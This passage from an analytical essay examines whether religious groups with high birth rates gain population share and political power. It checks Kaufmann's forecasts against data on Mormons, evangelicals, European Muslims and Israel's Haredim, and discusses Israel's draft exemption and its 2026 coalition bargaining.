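The second effect was tiny compared with the liberal trend. Opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58% in 2004 to 25% in 2018, or more than 2 points a year. If births take thirty years to add 3 points, they add about 0.1 of a point a year. The contribution of births seemed to grow by 1.7 points over the period, although that increase could easily be due to chance. If the increase was real, opposition would have fallen by about 35 points without it, instead of 33.

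Vogl and Freese also express the effect as a number of people. In 2018, 54.8 million adults opposed same-sex marriage, 17% more than the 46.9 million who would have opposed it if family size had been unrelated to opinion. This is the same effect as the three or four points, but the percentage is larger because it is relative to the remaining opponents, a much smaller group than all adults.

Opinion on abortion hardly moved, which makes it a more interesting case for the takeover argument. If births raise opposition by three or four points a generation but opposition stays level, other influences must be lowering it by about as much. If those influences weakened, a fertility gap could decide the direction of change.

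Parents pass on these opinions imperfectly. Opposition was 28 to 40 points higher among parents of seven children than among childless people. The widest gap between people with different numbers of siblings was 24 to 25 points. The two comparisons involve different people, but a smaller gap would be expected if some children of conservative parents changed their minds. Most of the link between number of siblings and opinions disappears after adjusting for religion and education, so it probably reflects the kind of parents who have large families rather than an effect of growing up in one.

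The effect was mostly confined to views on sex, marriage and the family. Views on taxes, immigration and guns had little or no positive link with family size, and Republicans did not have more children than other people. Differences in family size were therefore making American society more conservative on these few questions without giving either party a lasting supply of voters.

Reweighting also assumes that people from families of each size would have held the same opinions if family sizes had been equal. A devout couple with two children instead of five might have put more effort into each child's religious upbringing, or sent both to college. Vogl and Freese acknowledge this and treat the result as a measure of how the population's makeup shifted, rather than a prediction of what opinions would have been if family sizes had been equal.

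### World religion from 2010 to 2020

Worldwide, switching outweighed births for at least one large group, people with no religion. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) combined more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and registers covering 201 countries and territories. In its data, people with no religion rose from 23.3% of the world's population to 24.2%, although they were older than religious people on average and had fewer children. The table adds fertility figures from Pew's *Factors driving religious change, 2010-2020* (2025), along with its switching figures for adults aged 18 to 54 in 117 countries and territories.

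| Group | Share in 2020 | Change since 2010 | Children per woman, 2010–15 | Left, per 100 raised in the group | Joined, per 100 raised in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | −1.8 points | 2.7 | 17.1 | 5.5 |
| Muslims | 25.6% | +1.8 points | 3.1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| No religion | 24.2% | +0.9 points | 1.7 | 7.5 | 24.2 |
| Buddhists | 4.1% | −0.8 points | 1.6 | 22.1 | 12.3 |

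Muslims gained through births and a young population, with almost no switching into or out of Islam. They grew mostly because they are concentrated in countries whose whole populations grew quickly. The Muslim share of the population rose by five percentage points or more in only three countries, while the share with no religion rose that much in 35.

Births and age structure should have reduced the religiously unaffiliated's share of the population, so their growth must have come from people leaving religion, mostly Christianity. This inference is weaker than a full recomputation, because the surveys record switching over people's lifetimes and can't isolate the switching that happened within the decade.

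Over the long run, however, Christians would gain on the unaffiliated despite their losses from switching, if average rates held and child mortality were similar. Christians have 1.35 children per adult and lose a net 11.6% of those they raise, which gives a net growth factor of 1.19. People with no religion have 0.85 children per adult and a net gain of 16.7% from switching, which gives 0.99. Higher child mortality in the poorer Christian countries would narrow the difference but probably not eliminate it.

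Christians' share of the population nevertheless fell from 2010 to 2020. One likely reason is that people have recently been leaving Christianity faster than the average rate for everyone aged 18 to 54. Another is that people whose Christian parents didn't raise them as Christians don't count as having switched. People of many ages can also leave within a few years, whereas a difference in fertility takes a generation to have much effect. So the decade is good evidence that switching can outweigh births for a while, but weaker evidence that it can keep doing so.

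How much of a religious change a study attributes to switching also depends on the year it starts from. Pew Research Center (2022) projected the religious makeup of the United States to 2070, with and without switching after 2020. If switching continues at recent rates, Christians fall from 64% of the population in 2020 to 46% in 2070. If all switching had stopped in 2020, they would still fall to 54%, even though the projection uses fertility rates of 1.9 children for Christian women and 1.6 for unaffiliated women. Switching after 2020 therefore accounts for only 8 of the 18 points of decline.

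Part of the remaining fall comes from immigration, which helps other religions grow from about 6% of the population to about 12%. Much of the rest comes from Christians being older. American Christians are 43 on average, compared with 33 for unaffiliated Americans, largely because so many young people have already left Christianity. The model counts the future children of those who left as a demographic effect, but a study that began in 1990 would have counted those children as an effect of switching.

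### Secularisation and small families in France

A few decades may be too short for differences in birth rates to outweigh changes of religion. France provides a test covering about 250 years. Its birth rate began to fall in the eighteenth century, before the Revolution and more than a hundred years ahead of the rest of Europe. *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (Blanc, 2026) documents the decline with family trees from public genealogy websites, and finds that its timing across regions and individuals was strongly associated with a loss of religion. An earlier version, *Modernization Before Industrialization*, attributes most of the decline to secularisation.

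Birth rates alone cannot explain why secularism survived in France. Suppose, for illustration, that devout and secular people were equally numerous at first and that the devout had 20% more children in each of eight generations. If no one had changed sides, the devout would now be 81% of the population. A net loss of one-twelfth of their children to the secular side in each generation would have kept them at half. According to Pew Research Center, only 46% of people in France were Christian in 2020, so under these assumptions the net loss must have been larger.

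The 20% figure is invented, and the real gap may not have lasted. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2019) found that fertility control spread earlier to European societies that were linguistically and culturally closer to the French, which suggests that people copied it from their neighbours. Devout French families could have copied it too. If they did within two or three generations, their advantage in births was brief, and it is less surprising that it didn't stop secularism.

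Researchers disagree about how much can be said about why birth rates fell first in France. Economists usually explain falling birth rates by economic development, which encourages parents to invest more in fewer children. But Blanc, in *570 million Frenchmen*, points out that eighteenth-century France was mostly poor, rural and illiterate, and that half of its children died before the age of five. This is evidence against the economic explanation, but it doesn't establish that secularisation was the cause. In an article in UCLA Anderson Review, Romain Wacziarg, who has worked with Blanc on French parish records, is more cautious. The data in that work don't show why France went first, and he offers Enlightenment ideas, hostility to the clergy and libertine novels as speculation.

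Small families might also weaken religion. Church Life Journal's *Sex and Secularization* argues that low fertility and detachment from churches go together around the world, but leaves open which causes the other. The answer matters less for the takeover argument than for economic history, because secularism spread in France even though the more secular places had fewer children early on.

### What these studies can't measure

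Each of these calculations changes births or switching while holding the other fixed, but in reality the two affect each other. Hout and colleagues classified women by their denomination when interviewed, so a woman who grew up Methodist, joined her husband's Baptist church and had four children there adds to the Baptist birth rate, even though she switched. Couples from different churches often settle on one. People who want few children may also be more likely to leave a church that expects many, in which case keeping them would lower its birth rate.

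Surveys that define religious groups broadly can miss a lot of switching. In Pew Research Center's 2023–24 survey of American religion, a Methodist who becomes a Southern Baptist doesn't count as having switched, because both are Protestants. Kelley's followers were trying to explain exactly this kind of change. When Pew Research Center (2025) also counted moves between Protestant denominational families and between subgroups of the unaffiliated, 49% of Americans had switched.

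Surveys of religious switching are especially likely to miss people who leave strict minorities, because they may still belong to the wider religion. Pew Research Center's *Religious switching into and out of Judaism* reports that fewer than 1% of Israelis raised Jewish no longer identify as Jewish. About one in eight young adults from Haredi homes has left the Haredim, but nearly all of them are still Jews, so they don't appear in that figure.

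General surveys also reach too few members of such groups. The Amish are about 0.12% of the American population, so Vogl and Freese's sample of 12,017 would have included 15 of them at most, even if the Amish answered surveys as readily as other people. Surveys can also miscount larger groups whose members live close together. The General Social Survey showed an apparent drop in the number of Mormons in the late 1990s because a city in another state had replaced one in Utah in its sample.

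Even a perfect survey of a large church would be little help in understanding the Amish, whose fertility advantage is much larger. If Christian women have 1.9 children and unaffiliated women 1.6, break-even retention is 84%, ignoring joiners. Only 66% of Americans in their thirties who grew up Christian are still Christian, which helps explain why births haven't protected the Christian share. For a group with six children per woman among neighbours with 1.6, break-even retention is 27%. The lowest Christian retention rate that Pew Research Center found in 80 countries was 49%, in Britain. An Amish community with that retention rate would still gain on its neighbours, as long as the women who stayed kept having six children each.

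## Forecasts of religious growth checked against what happened

The best-known forecast of religious growth through births appeared in Eric Kaufmann's 2010 book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* Kaufmann, then a political scientist at Birkbeck College in London, predicted that the developed world would become more religious and conservative in the long term, reversing decades or even centuries of secularisation. He expected this to happen through births, without mass conversions or a sudden change in the cultural mood.

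### Kaufmann's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Religious people have more children than secular people, and the strictest have the most.
2. Strict groups keep most of their children, because leaving one usually means giving up friends, family and an identity.
3. Both advantages will last for several generations.
4. Strict religion will therefore gain share until its growth outweighs secularisation.

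In a later article for the Institute for Family Studies, Kaufmann compared the process to a treadmill, with the belt's speed as the rate at which people leave religion and the incline as the fertility of the religious. He argued that switching and migration matter most in the short run and fertility in the long run. He expected secularisation in the United States to continue for decades and level off around the middle of the century. According to the Wilson Center's *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, an account of the book's launch, he expected the wider reversal "within the next century".

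So America being less religious than it was in 2010 doesn't refute him, but his premises can be checked now. If a group's retention is already below break-even, it isn't on course to become dominant by 2100 unless something changes.

### American evangelicals, the Quiverfull movement and Hispanic Catholics

Skirbekk, Kaufmann and Goujon's *Secularism, fundamentalism, or Catholicism?* (2010) projected American religion from 2003 to 2043, allowing for births, migration and switching among 11 groups. It projected that Protestants would fall from 47% of the population to 39%, Hispanic Catholics would rise from 10% to 18%, and the nonreligious share would peak before 2043.

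The Protestant decline came much faster than forecast. Protestants fell from 51% of American adults in 2007 to 40% in 2023–24, according to *Religious switching* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025). The two sources measure slightly different things, but this is a drop of 11 points in about 16 years, compared with a forecast drop of 8 points in 40 years.

Evangelicals also lost share, especially among the young, though less than mainline Protestants did. Their fertility advantage, like that of American Christians in general, is too small to make up for their losses. An analysis from the Institute for Family Studies estimates that religious Americans would need about 2.4 children each to offset the people they lose.

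Heaney's *In The Grim Darkness of the Far Future, Are There Only Mormons?* reran a 2015 model of births and religious switching with newer survey data. Evangelical retention had risen from about 65% to 72%, and in his projection evangelicals, who also attract converts, overtake the nonreligious in about a century. Part of the rise in retention may come from classification, because he had to sort members of historically Black churches, which keep more of their children, into the evangelical and mainline categories.

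Kaufmann's argument relied less on evangelicals in general than on a committed core, such as the Quiverfull movement, whose members reject birth control. The movement had only tens of thousands of members. If a group of 50,000 doubled every 18 years from 2010, it would reach 1.6 million in 2100, about half a percent of today's American population. Kaufmann expected the movement to have a wider effect through evangelical homeschooling, which he estimated involved one to three million people.

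Nobody seems to have measured Quiverfull fertility or retention, so the only available proxy is homeschooling, and it is a poor one. The share of American schoolchildren taught at home rose from 2.2% in 2003 to 3.3% in 2016, then fell to 2.8% in 2019. In 2016 only 16% of homeschooling parents gave religious instruction as their main reason. The pandemic then led many families to homeschool for unrelated reasons, so later figures are an even worse proxy. Vision Forum, the organisation at the centre of the movement, closed after its leader resigned in 2013. The movement seems to have stalled, but the evidence is thin.

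Hispanic Catholics' fertility and retention both fell short of forecasts. Their total fertility rate of 2.6 to 3 in the 1990s and 2000s overstated eventual family size, because migrants often have children soon after they arrive. Completed families averaged between 2.2 and 2.6 children, and Hispanic fertility in the United States has since dropped below replacement. Smith and colleagues found that 43% of Americans raised Catholic no longer identify as Catholic, and that 8.4 people have left for each one who joined.

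On a steady path from 10% to 18%, Hispanic Catholics would have been about 14% of the population by 2023. Hispanic Americans are about a fifth of the population, so about 70% of them would have to be Catholic for that share to be right, but fewer than half of Hispanic teenagers are Catholic.

### Mormons and the forecast of 63 million

Kaufmann's book also cited a projection by the sociologist Rodney Stark for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are widely known as Mormons. According to Deseret News, Stark calculated that the church would have 63.9 million members in 2080 if it grew 30% a decade and 267.5 million if it grew 50%. Both rates were well below the 61% average of the previous three decades. The table compares the membership implied by each rate in the intervening years with the church's own count, in millions.

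| Year | Growth of 30% a decade | Growth of 50% a decade | Church's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 14.1 |
| 2020 | 13.2 | 23.5 | 16.7 |
| 2025 | 15.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |

The church's reported membership is still 18% above Stark's low projection, although his forecast is commonly used as an example of a failed one. The margin was 38% in 2010, and membership has grown since 2020 at a rate of about 15% a decade. If that rate continued, membership would fall behind the low projection around 2040 and reach about 39 million in 2080.

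The LDS Church also counts its members generously. *The End of Growth?* (Stewart, 2022) reports that the church keeps people it can't locate on its records until they would be 110. Stewart cites research comparing the rolls with censuses and surveys, which found a match of about 90% in the United States and only 28% elsewhere. He estimates that active membership is less than half the official total and will probably peak at or just below 6 million, according to the Salt Lake Tribune's *Why meteoric LDS Church growth has flamed out* (2023).

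A 1996 projection by Bennion and Young was far less accurate than Stark's. They forecast between 36.4 and 121 million Latter-day Saints by 2020, but the church reported 16.7 million. According to Stewart, they noticed that growth had fallen by at least half in the early 1990s in every region except Africa, and wondered whether a new trend had begun. Their lowest forecast assumed that growth would continue at the rates of those years.

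Kaufmann's thesis is about growth through births, so the source of growth matters more than the total. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) reports that in 2025 it baptised a record 385,490 converts and added 91,835 children of members. Children were only 19% of new members, which is close to the opposite of the pattern Kaufmann described. The number of children added each year has fallen by a quarter since 2010, when it was about 121,000, while total membership has grown by a quarter.

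In the United States, Mormon retention fell first. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reports that 54% of people raised in the church remain Mormon, down from 70% in a 2008 report, and Stewart gives 64% for 2014. Kaufmann assumed 3.4 children per Mormon woman against a national average of 2.1, which makes break-even retention 62%. Mormons were just above that level in 2014 and are now well below it, even if their families stayed as large as he assumed. Surveys reach few people who grew up Mormon, so the 54% could be off by several points, but retention declined across three successive surveys. In Heaney's model, updating the data cut the Mormons' long-run share of Americans from nearly 25% to 5%, although he still found that they had the most children of any group, at three per woman.

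Kaufmann expected the Mormon share of the population in Utah and Idaho to keep rising. Axios' *Pew* (2025) reports that Utah's share fell over a decade from 55% to 50% of those surveyed. People moving into the state could explain some of the decline. Utah's total fertility rate has also fallen below replacement.

### Muslims in Europe and the Middle East

The Muslim share of Europe's population has grown, as Kaufmann and many others expected. Diamant's *The Future of Religion in Europe* (2026) reports the Pew Research Center's latest projection, in which the Muslim share doubles to 13% by 2070 and a slim majority of Europeans remain Christian.

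Migration supplied 60% of the growth in Europe's Muslim population from 2010 to 2016, and very large families contributed little. Between 2005 and 2010, Muslim women in Europe had about 2.2 children each, compared with 1.5 for other women. If that gap lasted fifty years and every child stayed Muslim, a 6.5% Muslim share of the population would rise to about 12% without further migration. The Muslim fertility rate rose to 2.6 between 2010 and 2016, but some of that rise probably reflected a burst of births soon after migrants arrived, which also inflated the figures for Hispanic Americans. Researchers had documented the same pattern earlier among Turkish women in Germany.

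Kaufmann argued that devout Muslims in the Middle East would have more children than less devout ones and make the region more religious. Fertility there has fallen below three children per woman overall, and to around replacement in several Gulf states. Conservative rules did not stop the birth rate from falling steadily in Saudi Arabia, which banned oral contraceptives in 1975 and gave male guardians control over much of women's lives.

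Very few people there stop calling themselves Muslim, so retention in the narrow sense has held. Commitment is less certain. Adults under 40 are 12 percentage points less likely than older adults to pray daily, although some may pray more as they age. Kaufmann's forecast depends on whether devout parents raise equally devout children, which a question about religious identity can't measure.

### The forecast that Israel's Muslims would outgrow its Jews

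Some Israelis once feared that high Muslim fertility would end the country's Jewish majority. This seemed plausible because Muslim women had far more children than Jewish women in 1960, and almost no Muslims in Israel become Jews.

The forecast failed because it assumed both birth rates would stay fixed. Muslim fertility fell sharply, while Jewish fertility rose a little from its lowest point, though forecasters might have expected it to decline as it did in other rich countries. Jewish women in Israel now have more children than Muslim women, partly because of the Haredim, though other Jews also have above-replacement fertility. Immigration also added to the Jewish population.

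The forecast for Israel's Muslims is the most useful of the failed forecasts for judging projections about the Haredim, because it involved the same country, similar methods and a larger group. Israel's Muslims mostly had their own towns, schools and language, which kept them a distinct community but did not keep their families large.

### Finnish Laestadians and Dutch Calvinists

Kaufmann also pointed to two strict Protestant groups in Europe. One is the Laestadians, a revival movement among Finnish Lutherans, whose women had about 5.5 children each in the 1980s. Finland publishes no birth rates by religion, so the best evidence comes from places where many Laestadians live. In Larsmö, a town of about 5,500 people, births in 2019 and 2020 implied a rate of 3 to 3.5 children per woman. The town has been growing fast enough to double in about 45 years. The number of residents drops sharply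 at the age when adulthood begins, but young people may be leaving for university rather than leaving the faith. Laestadian fertility has probably fallen a long way, and the share of children who stay in the faith is unknown.

Orthodox Calvinists in the Netherlands cluster in towns such as Urk and Staphorst, where the annual number of births stayed flat for thirty years while the national number fell by about 15%. The region's birth rates have been converging with the rest of the country's. The SGP, the political party many orthodox Calvinists support, has stayed at about 2% of the national vote. This is only weak evidence that their children are leaving the faith, because higher fertility would have added little to the party's vote anyway. If births in these towns are typical of orthodox Calvinists, the group's share of national births rose by a little under a fifth, which would eventually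 take a 2% party to about 2.4%. Their fertility advantage has been too small to matter nationally, whatever happened to retention.

### Four claims that the forecasts combined

Forecasts of this kind tend to treat four claims as one, and they have fared very differently.

Strict groups usually gain share within their own religion. Conservative Protestants gained on mainline Protestants, Haredim are gaining on other Jews, and strict Amish churches have high enough birth and retention rates to gain on lenient ones. This is often partly because moderates leave religion, which makes the remaining believers stricter on average without adding to their number. The pattern has limits, though, as Heaney found that only 21% of Americans raised attending Mass weekly still do so as adults.

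Most strict religious groups have not increased their share of a national population. The Haredim in Israel are the one large exception, and the Amish are a very small one. Mormons have stayed at about 2% of American adults.

Kaufmann's forecast of an American plateau looks more accurate. Smith (2025), in *Religion Holds Steady in America*, found that the long decline in religion had paused since about 2020. Christianity Daily's *7 in 10 Americans Identify With a Religion* (2026) reports that 70% of adults identified with a religion in 2026, compared with 71% in 2020. PRRI (2026) surveyed 40,000 adults in 2025 and also found little change, with 28% unaffiliated. If the pause lasts, secularisation will have levelled off a couple of decades earlier than Kaufmann expected.

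Births can't be the main reason the decline in the Christian share slowed. Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025), in *Religion, fertility and child-rearing*, found that Christians aged 40 to 59 had 2.2 children on average and people with no religion had 1.8. That gap would add about four percentage points to the religious share in a generation, or a little over 0.1 points a year. The Christian share had been falling by about one point a year despite the same fertility gap, so religious switching must have slowed.

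It is also too early to call the pause permanent. Cooperman (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, found no clear evidence that any birth cohort had become more religious, and older Americans, who are more religious, will keep dying. Kaufmann thought secularism would struggle because secular people have few children. But Smith and colleagues found that the share of people raised without a religion who stayed that way rose from 53% in 2014 to 73% in 2023–24.

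The claim that religion is gaining *worldwide* rests on projections. Boorstein's *Muslims to outnumber Christians worldwide by 2035, study finds* (2026), in the Washington Post, reports that Pew expects the unaffiliated share of humanity to fall sharply by 2070, largely because China will lose an estimated 421 million people. That may well happen, but Pew's earlier projections also had the unaffiliated share falling, and it rose between 2010 and 2020. Pew also now expects Muslims to outnumber Christians by 2035, whereas Pew Research Center (2015) projected near parity in 2050.

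Strict groups play little part in this. Conrad Hackett, who co-led the project, told the Post that 74% of Muslim growth will take place in countries that already have Muslim majorities. The world could become more religious even as nearly every country became less so, because the populations of religious countries grew faster. Kaufmann wrote little in his book about sub-Saharan Africa, where this effect matters most and future birth rates are hardest to predict.

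World population is still growing, but the claim that it will keep growing now looks doubtful. Fertility is barely above two children per woman and falling in most places. Mbah's *Decline in marriage and relationships among factors driving global fertility slump* describes a September 2026 study that calls the fall unprecedented and links it to fewer relationships, economic insecurity, later parenthood and changing attitudes to having children. Catholic World Report's *Report projects U.S. population decline as birth rates remain low* (2026) covers a projection that the American population will shrink. Kaufmann's conclusion is about religious groups' shares of the population, so it would still hold if the total fell.

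### What the growing groups had in common

Kaufmann deserves credit for saying in advance which groups had the best prospects. His later article named the Amish, the Hutterites, ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Jews and "to some degree" Mormons, whom it described as the least cohesive of these groups, with the smallest fertility advantage. Mormons later fell below break-even, while Amish numbers have kept doubling roughly every two decades and Haredi women still have more than six children each. But even for the Haredim, his strongest case, early accounts overstated the numbers. The Immanent Frame's *Demography and de-secularization* (2010) described them as a third of Israel's school-age population, but fifteen years later Haredi schools taught only about a fifth of pupils.

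The obvious difference is that the Amish and the Haredim are harder to leave than the other groups, which fits the retention figures well. A Mormon in Utah usually attends public school, speaks the same language as everyone else and can stop going to church without learning a new way of life. Someone who leaves the Amish or the Haredim often has to find new friends, new work and an education at the same time.

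Separateness alone doesn't explain the high birth rates of the Amish and Haredim. Family size fell steeply among Israel's Muslims, who were separate and stayed Muslim, and among the Hutterites, who were more isolated than the Amish or Haredim. The Amish and Haredim also seem to have a way of life in which large families remain affordable and bring respect, helped by family workshops among the Amish and state subsidies among the Haredim. A group needs both separateness and such a way of life to keep growing, and changes in land prices, work or government policy can end that way of life even if the group stays separate.

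Two successful groups are a small sample from which to draw a general rule, and there may be others that nobody has noticed. Heaney imagines a sect with one in 10,000 Americans, four children per woman and 73% retention. It would be too small for his data to detect, but if those rates held for a few hundred years, it would make up most of the country.

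## Political records of whether larger numbers brought control

A group can grow for generations without gaining much power. Its members may not vote or may want little from the government, and the rest of the population can change the rules while it still has the votes. A group's influence is its size multiplied by its influence per head, the average member's effect on collective decisions. Births change a group's size slowly, but an election or a court ruling can change its influence per head within weeks.

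### Votes and seats in Israel

The Haredi share of Israel's population tripled from 4% in 1980 to 12% in 2020, according to Lintl's *The Culture War over Israel’s Identity* (2020). The community has two parties in the Knesset, Israel's 120-member parliament, which is elected by proportional representation. United Torah Judaism (UTJ) represents Haredim of European descent. Shas represents Sephardic Haredim and has also attracted many less strictly observant Sephardic voters. The table gives both parties' results in selected elections.

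| Election | UTJ | Shas | Total seats | In the government formed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 4 | 10 | 14 | Yes |
| 2003 | 5 | 11 | 16 | No (UTJ joined in 2005) |
| 2013 | 7 | 11 | 18 | No |
| 2015 | 6 | 7 | 13 | Yes |
| 2022 | 7 | 11 | 18 | Yes |
| 2026 | 7 | 6 | 13 | Undecided on 6 December |

The two Haredi parties have one seat fewer than they had thirty years ago. One reason is that many Haredim are too young to vote. The Jerusalem Post reports that 57% are under 19. If Haredim are 13% or 14% of the population and a little over a fifth of its children, they are about 9% or 10% of its adults. Their share of adults will stay below their share of the population as long as their families stay large.

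The lag is already shrinking in some places. The Jerusalem Post found that new voters made up about 24% of the electorate in Elad, a Haredi city, before the 2026 election, compared with 7% to 8% in better-off communities. A UTJ lawmaker proposed lowering the voting age to 17, which could add about 120,000 voters, according to Ynetnews' *Haredi lawmakers push to lower voting age*. But if a fifth of these new voters were Haredi and all of them voted, the Haredi parties would gain well under one seat, since most of the new votes would go to other parties.

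The other reason is that Shas depends on voters who aren't Haredi. Nearly all of UTJ's voters are Haredi, and it has grown from four seats to seven since 1996. Its vote rose by 18.5% between 2015 and 2019, roughly in line with Haredi population growth, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Election results show haredi public voted overwhelmingly for their parties*. But UTJ had already won seven seats in 2013, and more than a decade of further growth has not yet brought an eighth.

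In Israel's October 2026 election, Shas fell from 8.25% of the vote to 5.26%. Drukman (2026), in *How Netanyahu's bloc gained 83,000 votes but lost 11 Knesset seats*, suggests that Shas drove away religious and traditional voters by firmly opposing the draft of Haredi men. Al-Monitor's *Israeli ultra-Orthodox party thuds from kingmakers to election losers* (2026) reports that support for Shas fell 37% among working-class Sephardic voters outside its Haredi core.

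Higher turnout also hurt Shas. The electorate had grown by 5.4% since 2022, but the number of people voting rose by 19%. Shas lost about 95,000 votes. Even if it had kept them all, its share of the vote would have fallen to 6.9%, so higher turnout among other people explains a little under half of its decline. A community whose members nearly all vote already has few nonvoters left to mobilize.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *What Motivates Haredi Voters?* explains why Haredi turnout is high. Rabbis treat voting for the right party as a religious duty, and party workers check who has voted and go to the homes of those who haven't. In a 2025 survey, 36% of Haredim said they would vote for the same party as before whatever happened, compared with 7% of the general public. Two new parties tested this loyalty in 2026, one for draft evaders and one for working Haredim who favour more integration.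 Freid (2026), in *Shas and United Torah Judaism fear further losses*, reports that each had about 9,000 votes with most ballots counted. Each needed about 185,000 to enter parliament.

### Bargaining over coalitions

Haredi parties have had influence far beyond their share of seats because no Israeli party wins a majority by itself. A government normally needs the support of 61 members. After the 2022 election, Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc had 64 seats, including 11 for Shas and seven for UTJ, so either party could have ended his majority by leaving.

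This power depends little on the number of seats, as the table of results shows. The Haredi parties were out of government with 18 seats in 2013 but back in with 13 in 2015. JNS's *How Haredi parties mastered Israeli politics* attributes their exclusion in 2013 to a pact between Yair Lapid and Naftali Bennett, who refused to enter Netanyahu's government separately and together had enough seats that he did not need the Haredim.

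The influence of Israel's Haredi parties began to grow in 1977, when Likud ended three decades of Labor rule and the two main blocs started competing for partners. In return for their support, Prime Minister Menachem Begin removed the limit on the number of religious students exempt from the army and increased funding for their institutions. The political scientist Gilad Malach told JNS that studying for many years and never serving became much more common after that. When the Haredi parties returned to government after the 2022 election, funding for yeshivas (religious academies) and kollels (academies for married men) rose by about 50%, according to Malach.

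Haredi parties' bargaining power helps sustain the way of life that produces large families, and those families later supply more voters. The number of yeshiva and kollel students rose by 83% in a decade, from 92,500 to about 169,500. Haredi population growth of 3.5% to 4.2% a year would explain only a 40% to 50% rise. The OECD finds that recent policy, including higher yeshiva funding, has mostly strengthened Haredi men's reasons not to work.

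A party that can join either side can bargain for more than one already committed to a side. JNS notes that the Haredi parties have become a fixed part of the right-wing bloc since 2013. When that bloc fell to 53 seats in 2026, the Haredi parties had no guaranteed way into government.

### The draft exemption

Military service is compulsory for most Jewish Israelis. In 1948 the first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, exempted about 400 yeshiva students. Tercatin, in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*, reports that about 80,000 Haredi men aged 18 to 24 are now eligible for service and have not enlisted, while the army says it urgently needs 12,000 recruits. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, 1.7% of draft-age Haredi men serve.

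The Knesset and the High Court have disputed draft exemptions for yeshiva students for nearly three decades. In 1998 the court ruled that the defence minister could not keep granting mass exemptions without legislation. The Knesset responded with the Tal Law of 2002, which the court struck down in 2012. While the Haredi parties were in opposition, the Knesset passed a law with enlistment targets. They had it weakened after returning to government in 2015, and the court struck down that version in 2017. The Jerusalem Post reports that the last legal basis for the exemption expired in June 2023. War began four months later, and in 2024 the court ruled that the state had to draft yeshiva students.

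The Haredi parties have been unable to reverse this, even with 18 seats and a sympathetic prime minister. In July 2026 the Knesset passed a law halting arrests of Haredi draft evaders, but the Supreme Court suspended it within hours (The Jerusalem Post, *High Court freezes law halting arrests of haredi draft evaders*). All nine judges voted to strike it down that September, and eight of them also found it unconstitutional (Baruch 2026, *Supreme Court unanimously strikes down law freezing arrests of haredi draft evaders*). The court's deputy president called it "clear discrimination in the enforcement of the law" (Jaffa 2026, *Israeli Supreme Court strikes down ‘unconstitutional’ freeze on arrests*).

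Most Haredi men still don't serve. Only 3,060 graduates of Haredi schools enlisted in 2024, about as many as ten years earlier, and many of them may no longer have considered themselves Haredi. But avoiding service now has harsher consequences. Yeshivas no longer receive state funding for close to 70,000 draft-age students, and men who ignore call-up orders risk arrest. Enforcement can also backfire. Ynet reports that when the army used payroll data to find recruits, some Haredi men stayed in yeshiva or worked off the books.

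The 2026 election gave Netanyahu's bloc 53 seats, the opposition 48 and the Arab parties 19, according to Israel National News' *Final election results released* (2026). Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief who led the largest opposition party, tried to form a government. After Bennett withdrew his support in early December, Eisenkot's party and its likely non-Arab partners had 47 seats. Adding UTJ's seven seats and the eight held by Ra'am, the smaller Arab party, would have given him 62, enough to govern without the larger Arab alliance, the Joint List.

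To get those seven seats, Eisenkot's party agreed to exempt an unlimited number of Torah students and to leave binding enlistment targets out of the law. Such an offer from a former general during a shortage of soldiers shows how much a few pivotal seats are worth. But UTJ's rabbis hesitated. The Jerusalem Post's *Gadi Eisenkot expected to announce government today as UTJ rabbis delay decision* explains that they feared government lawyers or the High Court would block the promises once the government was in office.

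On 6 December Eisenkot told Israel's president that he had formed a government relying on Arab parties, and promised new elections if he couldn't broaden it. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026) reported that UTJ's leaders were unlikely to agree that night. The Knesset had not yet voted on the government, so the Haredi parties could still win an exemption, go into opposition or face another election, with the same number of Haredim in Israel in each case.

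### What the exemption would cost by 2050

Malach and colleagues compare two versions of Israel in 2050, using the official projection that Haredim will be 24.4% of the population. In the "stagnation" scenario, each group keeps its present patterns of education, work and army service. In the "convergence" scenario, Haredim come to resemble other Jews in these respects.

| | Now | 2050, stagnation | 2050, convergence |
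|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | 78.1% | 75.8% | 79% |
| Eligible for a school-leaving certificate | 71% | 61.5% | about 84% |

Haredim are 23.5% of the young people designated for military service today, and would be 40% by 2050. If enlistment rates stagnated, only 45% of Israel's 18-year-old men would enlist. If Haredi men served at the same rate as other Jewish men, the army could shorten compulsory service by 11 months, adding about 1% to GDP each year. Replacing reservists with Haredi conscripts could add up to another 2%, because a reservist costs the economy 1.8 times as much as a regular soldier.

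The study's best-known figure, a GDP loss of about 10% or 160 billion shekels, is the gap between the two scenarios. It doesn't mean Israelis would be 10% poorer than they are today. The employment rates differ by only three points, which would account for a loss of about 4%. Most of the rest must come from Haredi workers' shorter hours and lower pay. The figure therefore depends on how much more they would earn with a different education, which is harder to predict than how many would have jobs. Using the institute's lower population projection of 22% would reduce the loss to about 9%. Full convergence within 25 years also seems very unlikely, so 10% is better read as an upper limit on what integration could achieve.

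Hadad and Finkel (2025) go further in *The Socioeconomic Conduct of the Ultra-Orthodox Sector*, arguing that a weaker economy would eventually be unable to pay for the army Israel needs. If they are right, the present arrangement can't last, regardless of who has the votes.

A simple calculation shows why growth may reduce a minority's influence per head. If each member of a group receives a benefit worth 100 and everyone else pays for it equally, each outsider pays about 1 when the group is 1% of the population, 15 when it is 13%, and 32 when it is 24.4%. The benefit per member stays the same, but outsiders have much more reason to oppose it. Shas may have met this resistance in 2026, when voters who had tolerated the exemption for decades left the party during a long war.

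### The child allowance cut of 2003

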